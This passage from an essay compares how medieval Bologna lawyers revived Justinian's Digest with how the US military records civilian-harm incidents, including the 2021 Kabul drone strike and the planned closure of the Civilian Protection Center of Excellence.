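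This is hard to explain unless the cases had preserved a good deal of the jurists' skill, but the Bologna lawyers also had to add a lot. They wrote notes between the lines and in the margins, explaining difficult words and pointing to other passages on the same subject. Where two jurists seemed to contradict each other, they looked for a difference between the cases that would let both be right. Teachers set disputed cases for students to argue. In the thirteenth century, Accursius combined the work of several generations into a standard commentary of nearly 100,000 notes. Justinian had forbidden commentaries on the *Digest* because he thought they would cause confusion, and he expected the text to be clear enough without them.

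The new readers also had experience with legal argument. Judges and notaries in northern Italy had been dealing with legal disputes, and scholars at Pavia were already interpreting the written law of the Lombards. In the Greek-speaking empire, lawyers had continued to use Justinian's law in translation. Legal argument had therefore never stopped, although hardly anyone in the West practised it on these cases. The revival shows that a collection of cases can still be useful after the people trained to use it are gone, if others with related skills take it up later, but it doesn't show what would happen if no such people were left.

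Medieval lawyers in Bologna could not ask Ulpian whether they had read him correctly. They used his opinions to settle disputes in cities quite unlike ancient Rome, and may often have attributed views to him that he never held. That matters less in law, where a reading can be useful even if the author didn't mean it. The lawyers also had as long as they liked to find the right passage, and as students they never had to practise doing it quickly. A soldier at a checkpoint would have only a few seconds to recognise that the case of the pruner who shouted too late was relevant.

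### Records of civilian deaths

In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the military mistook an aid worker for a bomber. The military already had a large collection of cases like this, but few people studied them. That December, Azmat Khan of *The New York Times* published an investigation based on more than 1,300 military assessments of reports that American air strikes had harmed civilians. Khan found that the assessments rarely tried to identify causes or lessons.

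In 2022 Lloyd Austin, the defense secretary, approved a plan to change this. It called for military commands to have specialists in civilian harm, and for a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to gather lessons from past incidents and help commanders use them. Congress wrote the center into law that year. In March 2025, American newspapers reported that the Pentagon, under Austin's successor, Pete Hegseth, was planning to close it.

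Closing the center would not erase the records, and a later office could take them up again, as the lawyers of Bologna did with the *Digest*. But the *Digest* preserves Ulpian's account of what he and his colleagues thought the barber should have considered. Someone reading most of these assessments in thirty years would learn where a bomb fell and whether the military believed the report of civilian deaths, but seldom what the people who approved the strike should have noticed.
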